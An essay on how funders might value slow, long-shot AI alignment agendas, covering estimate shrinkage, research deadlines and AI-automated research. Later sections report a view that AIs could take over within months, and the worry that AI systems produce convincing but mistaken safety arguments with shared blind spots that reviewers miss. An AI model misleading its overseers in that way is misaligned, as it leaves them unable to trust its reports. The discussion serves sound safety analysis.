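Researchers' estimate of their own chances may be much more optimistic than the base rate a funder has settled on. Karnofsky discussed how to combine the two in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He argued against multiplying several rough guesses together and acting on the result as if it were a measurement, even if the result is as likely to be too low as too high.

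Karnofsky gives the example of choosing between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for this by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 when he wrote. A beer with three five-star reviews gets a score of 3.97, and one with 100 five-star reviews gets 4.88.

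An alignment agenda has no reviews to count, but a funder can do something similar. The funder's prior is what they would expect of a project before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the best combined guess is

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

where m is the average of the prior, s is its standard deviation (a measure of spread), x is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Each number counts in proportion to its precision, so doubling the error cuts the weight of the estimate to a quarter.

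Karnofsky's illustration has a prior with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 10. The result depends almost entirely on how rough the estimate is:

| Standard deviation of the error | Combined guess |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

When the error is as large as the estimate, a larger estimate is worth less. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 is worth about 0.1, while one of 100 with an error of 100 is worth about 0.01. Karnofsky uses this to justify refusing Pascal's mugger.

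Estimates of risk reduction are often wrong by a factor of ten, so it makes sense to apply the formula to their logarithms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical project removes 1 basis point per billion dollars, which is near the middle of the range that Rethink Priorities considered possible, and that the prior's standard deviation is a factor of about three. The agenda's own estimate is 30 basis points, as for the invented programme, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The formula then gives a median of about 2 basis points. The expected value is higher, about 3.4, because in this model the true figure could be many times larger than 2 but cannot be below zero.

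This is roughly a 90% discount, and many funders might apply one anyway to be cautious. But Karnofsky warns against fixed discounts, because the right discount depends on how far the estimate is from the prior. If the agenda's claimed value had been 3,000 basis points with the same error, a 90% discount would leave 300, while the formula would leave about 8.

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the essay, agreed that people should adjust their estimates, but saw this as a way to calculate expected value properly, not as a reason to stop maximising it. He also pointed out that the adjustment works in both directions, so a sceptic's rough estimate for an agenda should go up if it is far below the base rate.

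### Heavy tails

Ord's more important disagreement was that the prior need not be normal or log-normal. With a normal prior, a project ten standard deviations above average is practically impossible, so an estimate that high must be almost entirely error. If the value of projects is heavy-tailed, as it seems to be for start-ups, a few projects really are that good, and the estimate might be correct.

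A small change to Karnofsky's prior shows how much this matters. Suppose that 99% of projects follow his prior, with a standard deviation of 1, but the other 1% have a standard deviation of 10. An estimate with an error of 3 then gives these results:

| Estimate | Combined guess, normal prior | Combined guess, with 1% unusual projects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 2 | 18 |

If the estimate is 10, the project is still more likely to be an ordinary one whose estimate is high by chance. Chance is so unlikely to produce an estimate of 20 that a project with that estimate almost certainly belongs to the unusual 1%, and the funder can accept the estimate almost unchanged.

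This favours long shots only if the error is limited. A calculation with several guesses can easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and then the error has a heavy tail too. A very high estimate may mean that the funder has found a project as valuable as the contraceptive pill, or that somebody has guessed one of the probabilities badly. To tell which, Karnofsky looks for several lines of argument that are as unrelated as possible. Calculations that all rely on the same guess about world models would not help much.

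### The optimizer's curse

Funders usually choose the proposal that looks best out of many. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one will probably be too high, because overestimated projects are more likely to come top (the optimizer's curse).

For example, suppose that ten agendas would each remove exactly 1 basis point per billion dollars, and that the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The highest of the ten estimates would typically be around 30 basis points. The invented programme's 30 basis points could therefore be the estimate for an ordinary project that a funder picked because its estimate was the highest of ten.

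A funder who never writes down a number has the same problem. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal comparisons between charities also involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option. Researchers are probably affected too. If they choose to work on whichever agenda looks most promising to them, the people who know an agenda best will tend to overrate it.

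In principle, combining each estimate with an accurate prior removes the curse. If all the estimates are equally rough and share a prior, they shrink in the same way and the same project stays on top. The ranking can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. For example, the agenda estimated at 30 basis points fell to about 3.4. An ordinary safety project estimated at only 5 basis points, but with a typical error of a factor of two, would fall to about 3.9 under the same prior. It would then rank slightly higher than the agenda, even though the agenda's original estimate was six times as high.

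### Is there a fair reference class?

All of this assumes the funder has a sensible prior, and many people would say alignment is too unusual for anyone to form one. No earlier programme had to control a system more capable than its designers, possibly by an unknown deadline. The closest comparison might be earlier alignment agendas, such as those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but there have been few, and it is hard to agree on which succeeded.

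Karnofsky accepts that reference classes are debatable even for ordinary charities. A deworming charity could be grouped with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. The choice matters a lot. Another commenter, David Barry, considered a claim that a type of health programme saved a life for $100, and assumed that this was better than 95% of charities. A typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, or for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

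Karnofsky thinks it is a mistake to take an estimate literally just because the prior is very uncertain, as some people do. Even a vague prior contains information, which can still matter when the estimate is also vague. He relies on intuition, which he thinks draws on more experience than he could put into a formula. He admits that this can become an excuse for believing what one wants. That danger seems especially serious in alignment, where nobody has the experience of finished projects that would train such intuitions.

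It is probably better to try several reference classes and see whether the decision changes. One could compare an agenda that still lacks its central idea with a famous conjecture, which has about a 6% chance of being resolved per decade, or with a drug that has not reached human trials, which has perhaps a 1% to 3% chance of success. Both comparisons are rough, but they make a few per cent a reasonable starting point for brain-like AGI safety or agent foundations. Narrow forms of guaranteed safe AI deserve a higher figure. If the researchers behind an agenda without a central idea claim a 30% chance of technical success, they should be able to explain why their programme is more like a vaccine than a cancer drug, which is less likely to succeed.

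## Whether the results would arrive in time

An agenda that would eventually work reduces the risk only if its results arrive in time to influence the first dangerously capable AI systems. Many long shots are slow, and several prominent forecasters now expect very powerful AI within two or three years. The chance of arriving in time may therefore be much smaller than the 20% assumed for the hypothetical $100 million programme.

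### Why the deadline is not the date of AGI

The results can be needed well before AGI exists. Developers choose a design and a training method long before they finish a system, so a reward function that Byrnes published a week before a company completed its first brain-like AGI would probably come too late. An AI could also be dangerous without matching people at everything, for instance if it were much better than them at AI research and at little else.

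The deadline can also fall after AGI, because the first AGI systems might be weak enough to contain, or governments might stop companies from building stronger ones. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that the key variable is how long it takes to get from understanding roughly how to build AGI to having strong superintelligence. The commenter guessed that each doubling of that period could be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future.

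Research agendas have different deadlines. A DNA synthesis machine that makes only approved sequences would be useful whenever laboratories installed it, as long as nobody had already made the virus it was meant to block. A theory of which AI designs keep their goals has to be ready while developers are still choosing a design.

### Current forecasts

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman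 AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares such forecasts with a Forecasting Research Institute panel's median forecast of 2050. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

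These forecasts can change quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their views had hardly changed. By November their views had changed a lot, mainly because the evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. In December 2025, Hassabis was still saying that human-level AI was five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

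Recent experience supports the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

The best evidence for a later deadline comes from work inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that AI completes 80% of real tasks at OpenAI that would take a person about 16 minutes, and 80% of those at Google that would take about nine. Extrapolations from benchmarks imply that AI can handle tasks more than 30 times as long. Naam's figures measure what AI can do now, so they don't rule out rapid progress, but they are a good reason to keep some probability on later deadlines. A funder should probably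 treat an early deadline as more likely than not while planning for a very wide range of dates.

### The discount for lateness

A simple model shows how much the deadline matters. Suppose research that would eventually succeed has a constant yearly chance of being finished, and the deadline has its own constant yearly chance of arriving. Both waiting times then follow exponential distributions. If the yearly rates are r for the research and d for the deadline, the average waits are 1/r and 1/d years.

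The research finishes at around time t with probability density r·e^(−rt), and the deadline is still ahead at that point with probability e^(−dt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible times gives

P(in time) = ∫ r·e^(−rt) · e^(−dt) dt = r / (r + d)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. With invented averages of 20 years for the research and 5 for the deadline, r is 0.05 and d is 0.2, so the chance of finishing first is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. This is the figure the invented programme used.

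The model assumes that researchers could finish tomorrow if they were lucky. But suppose they must first do s years of work that no amount of money can shorten. The deadline has to hold off for all of those years, which happens with probability e^(−ds), and only then does the original race begin:

P(in time) = e^(−ds) × r / (r + d)

If s is ten years, the chance falls from 20% to about 2.7%. The invented programme would then remove about 0.4 basis points instead of 3.

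The table keeps the same research and changes the average deadline. Its last column doubles the speed of everything except the ten fixed years.

| Average time to deadline | No fixed years | Ten fixed years | Ten fixed years, other work twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| 10 years | 33% | 12% | 18% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 40 years | 67% | 52% | 62% |

If the average deadline is five years, the results would have only a 13.5% chance of arriving in time even if a funder could make all the work outside the fixed part instantaneous. Cutting about two and a half years from the fixed part would help as much as doubling the speed of the rest.

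The same formula applies to the mathematical conjectures described earlier. Their half-life of 117 years implies a resolution rate of about 0.6% a year. A typical conjecture would therefore have about a 3% chance of being resolved before a deadline that was on average five years away, and about an 11% chance if the average were 20 years.

The model treats the research and the deadline as independent, which they are not. Whatever brings powerful AI closer may also speed up alignment research, especially if AI systems can take over unfinished work.

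### Serial and parallel research

Soares explains why more money may not speed up part of the work. Parallel research divides into pieces that many people can do at once, whereas in serial research each step depends on the one before. In his illustration, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years, of which 900 come in five-year chunks that different people could work on at the same time. The other 100 come in four chunks that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing it forward by two years would be fatal even if somebody did all 900 years of parallel work in exchange.

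Soares uses this to criticise researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying that they advance alignment more. He thinks they are usually using up serial time, the scarcer resource, to get more parallel work done.

Studying how current models behave is fairly parallel, because hundreds of people can run experiments at once, but finding the right concepts is more serial. Soares doubts that a crowd could have produced general relativity without somebody spending years rethinking the basic ideas. Sometimes a field needs a new generation of researchers who were trained on the old ideas but are young enough to replace them. If alignment needs several rounds of such rethinking, five years will not be enough, however many people join.

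His 25 years are invented, like the ten above, and nobody has measured how much of alignment is serial. Many researchers may also help with conceptual work by trying different starting points, although each attempt would still take time. The distinction between serial and parallel work is still sound. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a similar point about automated AI research, and rejects the common assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion. If AI developers face the same limit, the deadline may be later too.

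Agent foundations is probably the most serial of the long-shot agendas. Soares expects it to fail but concludes that it deserves far more effort, because serial work that nobody starts now will be even less likely to finish later. Funders could reasonably agree with him or give up on the agenda, depending on the deadline. Starting a 25-year project immediately matters a great deal if the deadline is 26 years away, but makes no difference if it is three years away.

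### Brain emulation as a worked case

Whole brain emulation has unusually detailed estimates of time and cost. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 in the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, so researchers need much cheaper methods.

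In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion to that report, Schons guesses that a convincing model of a mouse brain would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. These guesses are optimistic and assume that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse model could take ten years longer and the human model 20 to 50 years longer.

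*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, broadly accepts these dates but notes that they seem to be for emulating a generic brain that cannot learn. Emulating a particular trustworthy person would be harder. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so emulation would almost certainly come afterwards.

Even with superintelligent help, researchers would still have to grow neurons and prepare tissue. The memo estimates how long the main steps would take after AGI:

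| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Test the method on mice | 2–4 months |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months |

Most of the scanning can be done in parallel. About 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year, and about 64,000 could do it in three months. But each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature, and researchers would not want to destroy a human brain before the method had worked on a mouse. The author considers six months very optimistic and more than a year realistic.

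Money spent before AGI would shorten this only slightly, because later AI could redo most of the intellectual work and nobody can do the hardest step in advance. The memo estimates the effect of an extra $100 million:

| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation by then | Extra grant's share of the total | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
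| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The memo's author sees no way for emulations to matter if companies keep improving AI at full speed. They could matter if governments agreed to a worldwide moratorium soon after AGI, but the emulations would have to be ready before it collapsed.

Suppose the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build, and the grant makes them ready Δ months earlier. The grant makes a difference only if the moratorium would have collapsed in the interval it saves, which has a probability of roughly

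h × Δ × e^(−hT)

If h is very small, the moratorium will probably last long enough without the grant, and if h is large, it will probably collapse before the emulations are ready even with the grant. The expression is greatest when h = 1/T, which means the moratorium lasts on average as long as the emulations take to build. The probability is then Δ/(eT). With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, that is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

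The author lowers this to 0.3%, since the timing is unlikely to be ideal. He or she also assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, a 10% chance that politics would allow a moratorium in that case, and a benefit of 1,000 basis points if the emulations arrive before the collapse. The expected reduction in risk is 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points for $100 million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. This is near the bottom of the range that Rethink Priorities considered possible, and one hundredth of the figure for the invented programme. Using the 0.9% ceiling instead of 0.3% would give only about 0.9 basis points per billion dollars.

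The months in the first table have some basis in laboratory practice, but the months saved, both 10% figures, the 0.3% and the 1,000 basis points are the author's guesses. Raising both 10% figures to 30% would multiply the estimate by nine. The memo also leaves out any value emulations might have after the transition to AGI. The author used Claude, an AI model, extensively for the calculations and the writing, and Claude largely produced the appendices.

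Even so, the low estimate is fairly convincing. The most generous timing only triples it, and the physical steps make it hard to argue that $100 million would save many months. The memo's estimate for small grants is higher, at 1.5 basis points per billion for the first $10 million, compared with 0.05 for a $1 billion programme.

### Reasons the work might have more time

People who defend slow agendas often reply that the deadline could still be late. Almost all of the value in the earlier two-world example came from the late deadline, and this can be true even when a late deadline is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder sees an 80% chance of a world where the deadline is three years away on average and a 20% chance of one where it is 30 years away on average. Research that takes a fixed ten years plus another 20 on average has about a 0.5% chance of arriving in time in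 the early world and a 43% chance in the late one, or about 9% overall. A funder who rounded the 20% down to zero would underestimate the overall chance nearly twentyfold.

A pause in AI development could also delay the deadline. Lifland and colleagues call for a substantial slowdown, but their forecast assumes there won't be one. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, also wants a pause and thinks that without one, AIs could take over within six to twelve months. In the earlier example, where the average deadline is five years and the research takes exactly ten, a guaranteed five-year pause would raise the chance of being in time from 2.7% to 7.4% if alignment research continued during the pause. If the pause had only a 10% chance of happening, the chance of being in time would be about 3.2%. An agenda that depends on a pause competes for money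 with efforts to bring one about.

Byrnes can reply differently, because he is preparing for a kind of AI that he expects to come after language models. If language models level off, forecasts that extrapolate from their progress are of little use for estimating his deadline. If language models keep improving, they might help somebody invent brain-like AGI sooner. His own research could also bring the deadline closer if it showed people how the brain's learning algorithm works, so he wants researchers to work out how to shape a brain-like AGI's motives before they work out how it would learn.

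### Planning for the worlds where the work can matter

Assuming a late deadline makes some sense when deciding how to run a project, but not when deciding whether to fund it. Some funders say they should plan as if the deadline were late, because their work is useless otherwise. A researcher with a 25-year project does gain nothing by planning it around a three-year deadline. But a funder deciding whether to support that project still has to multiply its value by the probability of a late deadline.

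The table compares two invented projects that cost the same, with their value in basis points:

| | Early deadline (80%) | Late deadline (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 0.05 | 5 | 1.04 |
| Ordinary safety project | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |

If a funder considers only the world with a late deadline, the long shot looks five times as good as the ordinary project. Counting both worlds, the ordinary project is better unless the chance of a late deadline is above about 33%. The reasoning becomes wishful when the funder ignores the 80% chance of an early deadline, or raises the 20% chance of a late one because the project needs it. It is also wishful when the favourable world depends on a series of convenient events, as in the memo's case for emulation.

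Mowshowitz rejects plans that assume crucial events will come after 2027, as well as plans that would fail, with no fallback, if those events did come after 2027. That seems too strict for a single project, since a funder can support some work for each case, but it is good advice for the funder's portfolio as a whole.

Funders can also wait. If the funder in the 80–20 example postpones the long shot for five years, they will have to pay for it only if the deadline is still ahead, which has about a 32% chance. The chance that the research is in time falls from 9% to about 7.3%. The funder would keep about four fifths of the benefit for a third of the expected cost, and could spend the money on ordinary safety research in the meantime.

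The calculation assumes that the same people would be available in five years, which is doubtful in fields this small. It favours paying a few theorists to begin the serial work now and postponing expensive parallel work, such as buying thousands of microscopes, until a late deadline looks more likely.

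## How AI-automated research changes the odds

The earlier estimates of an agenda's chance of finishing in time mostly assume that people do the research. If AI systems did most of it, work that takes people ten years might take one or two, and a slow agenda could finish despite an early deadline. But the same systems would help companies build dangerous AI sooner, and they would speed up the ordinary safety research that competes with long shots for money.

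### Nesov's argument

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people should keep working on slow agendas even if powerful AI is only a few years away. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems may take over alignment research, first as assistants and later on their own, while the results can still matter.
2. How well people can direct these systems along a line of research depends on how well people already understand it.
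3. Unfinished work improves that understanding, even if people alone would need decades to finish it.
4. Partial progress made now therefore keeps its value even if the deadline is near.

If people had no unfinished research agendas to hand over, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this matters most for agent foundations, because work on today's language models may have short-term uses anyway. His argument holds even if a late deadline is unlikely, unlike the arguments for patience in the previous section.

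Automating the research requires a period in which AI is good enough to do it and people still control what it works on. Somebody must also choose to use it on the agenda. Nikola Jurkovic, commenting on the post, thought this choice would depend on the leaders of AI companies, and that theorists should therefore make their work credible to them now. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagreed because he expected at least one leading company to keep selling access to its best models, which would let theorists direct the research themselves. Two other commenters doubted this. Lucas Teixeira expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research, and Thane Ruthenis thought they might stop offering their best models to the public.

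So far the evidence is mixed. Anyone can pay to use very capable models, but OpenAI's best-known mathematical results come from a model it had not released as of late November 2026.

The commenter Charbel-Raphaël agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory would be more useful to an AI than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. Deep theory also takes time away from policy work and from making current systems safer. He also worried that if the agent foundations approach is wrong, handing it to AI could entrench the field's mistakes.

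His guess is close to what the earlier model gives for purely human research. For research that takes a fixed ten years, moving the average deadline from 20 years away to five years away cuts the chance of finishing in time from 30% to 2.7%, or about elevenfold. A funder who has already made that reduction shouldn't divide by ten again. If Nesov is right, they should raise their estimate somewhat to account for the chance that AI finishes what people started.

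Another reply argued that research meant to get companies to build a safer kind of AI is worth far more if it produces an alternative that is almost ready and has some support in the field than if it produces a few ideas for an AI to develop. Nesov answered that AI could quickly change how ready an idea is, and that replacing today's huge models within two years would take AI help in any case. That is fair, but companies commit to designs early, so a working prototype of a cognitive emulation system might influence their choice, while an outline probably wouldn't.

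### AI in mathematics

Mathematics offers the best evidence that AI could take over part of a theory-heavy agenda. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing open problems. OpenAI estimated that finding these results took about $2,000 of computing at its usual prices (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it translated the arguments into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Quartz (2026) reported that the translations left no steps unproved. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without properly citing them.

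A much larger release followed on 6 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave a model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt.

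Fewer than half of the mathematical results from OpenAI's model have machine-checked proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports about 42% of the main results, while Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The figures are compatible, because 42% of 372 main results would be about 156. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

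These results make the 6% chance of resolving a famous conjecture within a decade look out of date. If each family answered one of the 4,000 problems, the model solved about 9% of them, and it took hours. The problems were not a random sample of famous conjectures, so 9% can't replace the old figure, but a funder can now reasonably expect AI to prove many precisely stated theorems that an agenda needs.

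Agent foundations mostly lacks precise statements for AI to prove. A current model might well be able to prove that an algorithm can avoid unlimited losses to traders, as in the logical induction work described earlier, but somebody first had to see that this was a good test of whether probabilities are reasonable. AI may be able to pose questions too. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, and suggested that the model had. OpenAI did not respond when asked. But a new question in an established field is probably easier to find than a good definition of a goal.

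People who do this kind of theory have found AI much less helpful. In a LessWrong discussion that began in March 2026, *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher reported trying to give tasks to language models about once a day. The models were good at finding known facts, wrote useful code, and sometimes completed proofs that were technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. When asked later about Fable and Sol, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the researcher was still testing them. This is one group's experience, and it doesn't cover the unreleased model behind the October manuscripts.

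### AI in alignment research

AI does well at alignment research when it can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and received a score on three to five tests. It then shared the result with the others and tried again.

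For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because people submitted ideas without testing them, while the agents' best method was the highest scorer of about 150. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the people.

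Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. This appears to contradict Nesov's claim that human understanding helps people direct AI, but every agent had access to a survey of earlier human research. When the researchers removed the survey in a single test on flattery, the agents closed about 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%. The agents also relied heavily on the existing literature, and 98% of their methods for flattery built on the same published approach. So published research may strongly affect what AI tries, even if an expert's personal suggestion may add little. This supports Nesov's claim, but also Charbel-Raphaël's worry about entrenching bad ideas.

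Agents have done much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

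The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

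Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Still, the failures were in judging what to try and when to start again, the skills that agent foundations and brain-like AGI safety need most.

### The bottleneck formula

Speeding up one part of a project helps less than people might expect, because the rest still takes as long as before. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI does a share f of the work s times as fast. That share now takes f/s and the remainder still takes 1 − f, so the whole project is faster by a factor of

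1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

By Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If AI does 90% of the work 50 times as fast, the project takes 0.1 + 0.018 = 0.118 of the original time, so it is about 8.5 times as fast. If AI does only half of the work at that speed, the project is about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make the project only 10 times as fast in the first case and twice as fast in the second.

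The shares should be shares of time on the critical path, the sequence of steps that determines when the project finishes. A task that occupies hundreds of people barely counts if nobody else has to wait for it.

To compare the agendas, suppose that AI does proofs, code and computer experiments 50 times as fast as people, forms new concepts twice as fast, and does laboratory work and other physical measurement 1.25 times as fast. If p, c and l are the shares of the three kinds of work, the speed-up is 1/(p/50 + c/2 + l/1.25). All the speeds and shares in this table are invented, though the shares follow the bottlenecks described earlier:

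| Agenda | Proofs, code and experiments | Concepts | Physical work | Speed-up | Speed-up if AI forms concepts 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI, narrow uses | 90% | 10% | 0% | 15 | 36 |
| Heuristic arguments | 60% | 40% | 0% | 4.7 | 19 |
| Cognitive emulation | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.8 | 17 |
| Guaranteed safe AI, broad world models | 50% | 40% | 10% | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| Agent foundations | 30% | 70% | 0% | 2.8 | 13 |
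| Brain-like AGI safety | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.5 | 12 |
| Whole brain emulation | 30% | 10% | 60% | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Narrow forms of guaranteed safe AI rank first on either assumption. Proving that software meets its specification is close to what AI already does in mathematics, and the 20 person-years that seL4's proof took would be much less of an obstacle today. Whole brain emulation gains least, because neurons take months to mature however good the software is. The ranking of the other approaches depends mostly on how good AI becomes at forming concepts. If it becomes very good, agent foundations moves above the broad version of guaranteed safe AI, which still requires measuring the physical world.

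A large speed-up does not by itself make an agenda worth funding, since the agenda's key assumption may still be false.

### Checking what AI produces

The table leaves out the time people need to check the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can reliably tell whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. Fuzzy tasks are hard when human judgement is systematically wrong. Deciding whether a test on a weak model is evidence about a much stronger one may be such a task.

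Their main worry is that AI will produce a convincing but mistaken argument that the next system is safe. This could happen even if the AI has no hidden aims. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. AI may also make kinds of mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment an error may come to light only after developers release a dangerous system.

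Correlated errors make this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that three lines of evidence each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in 1,000. If copies of the same AI produced all three and share a blind spot, all three could miss it as often as one time in 10. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a reviewer could confirm every individual result and still draw the wrong overall conclusion.

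Formal proof helps with only part of this. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, shows how this can go wrong. OpenAI says finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code doesn't match the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does describe a valid solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs.

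That mismatch is probably harmless, but a similar one in a safety specification might not be. People working on guaranteed safe AI can at least concentrate on the world model and specification and let a computer check the rest. But definitions are most of what people want from agent foundations research, and no program can confirm that a definition of "goal" is right.

People also need time to understand AI-written proofs. OpenAI also claims to have proved part of another famous problem, on the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long, and that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. If checking AI-written theory took people 20% as long as the original research, the speed-up for agent foundations in the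 table would fall from 2.8 to 1.8.

AI might do some of the checking. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors. But both papers were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

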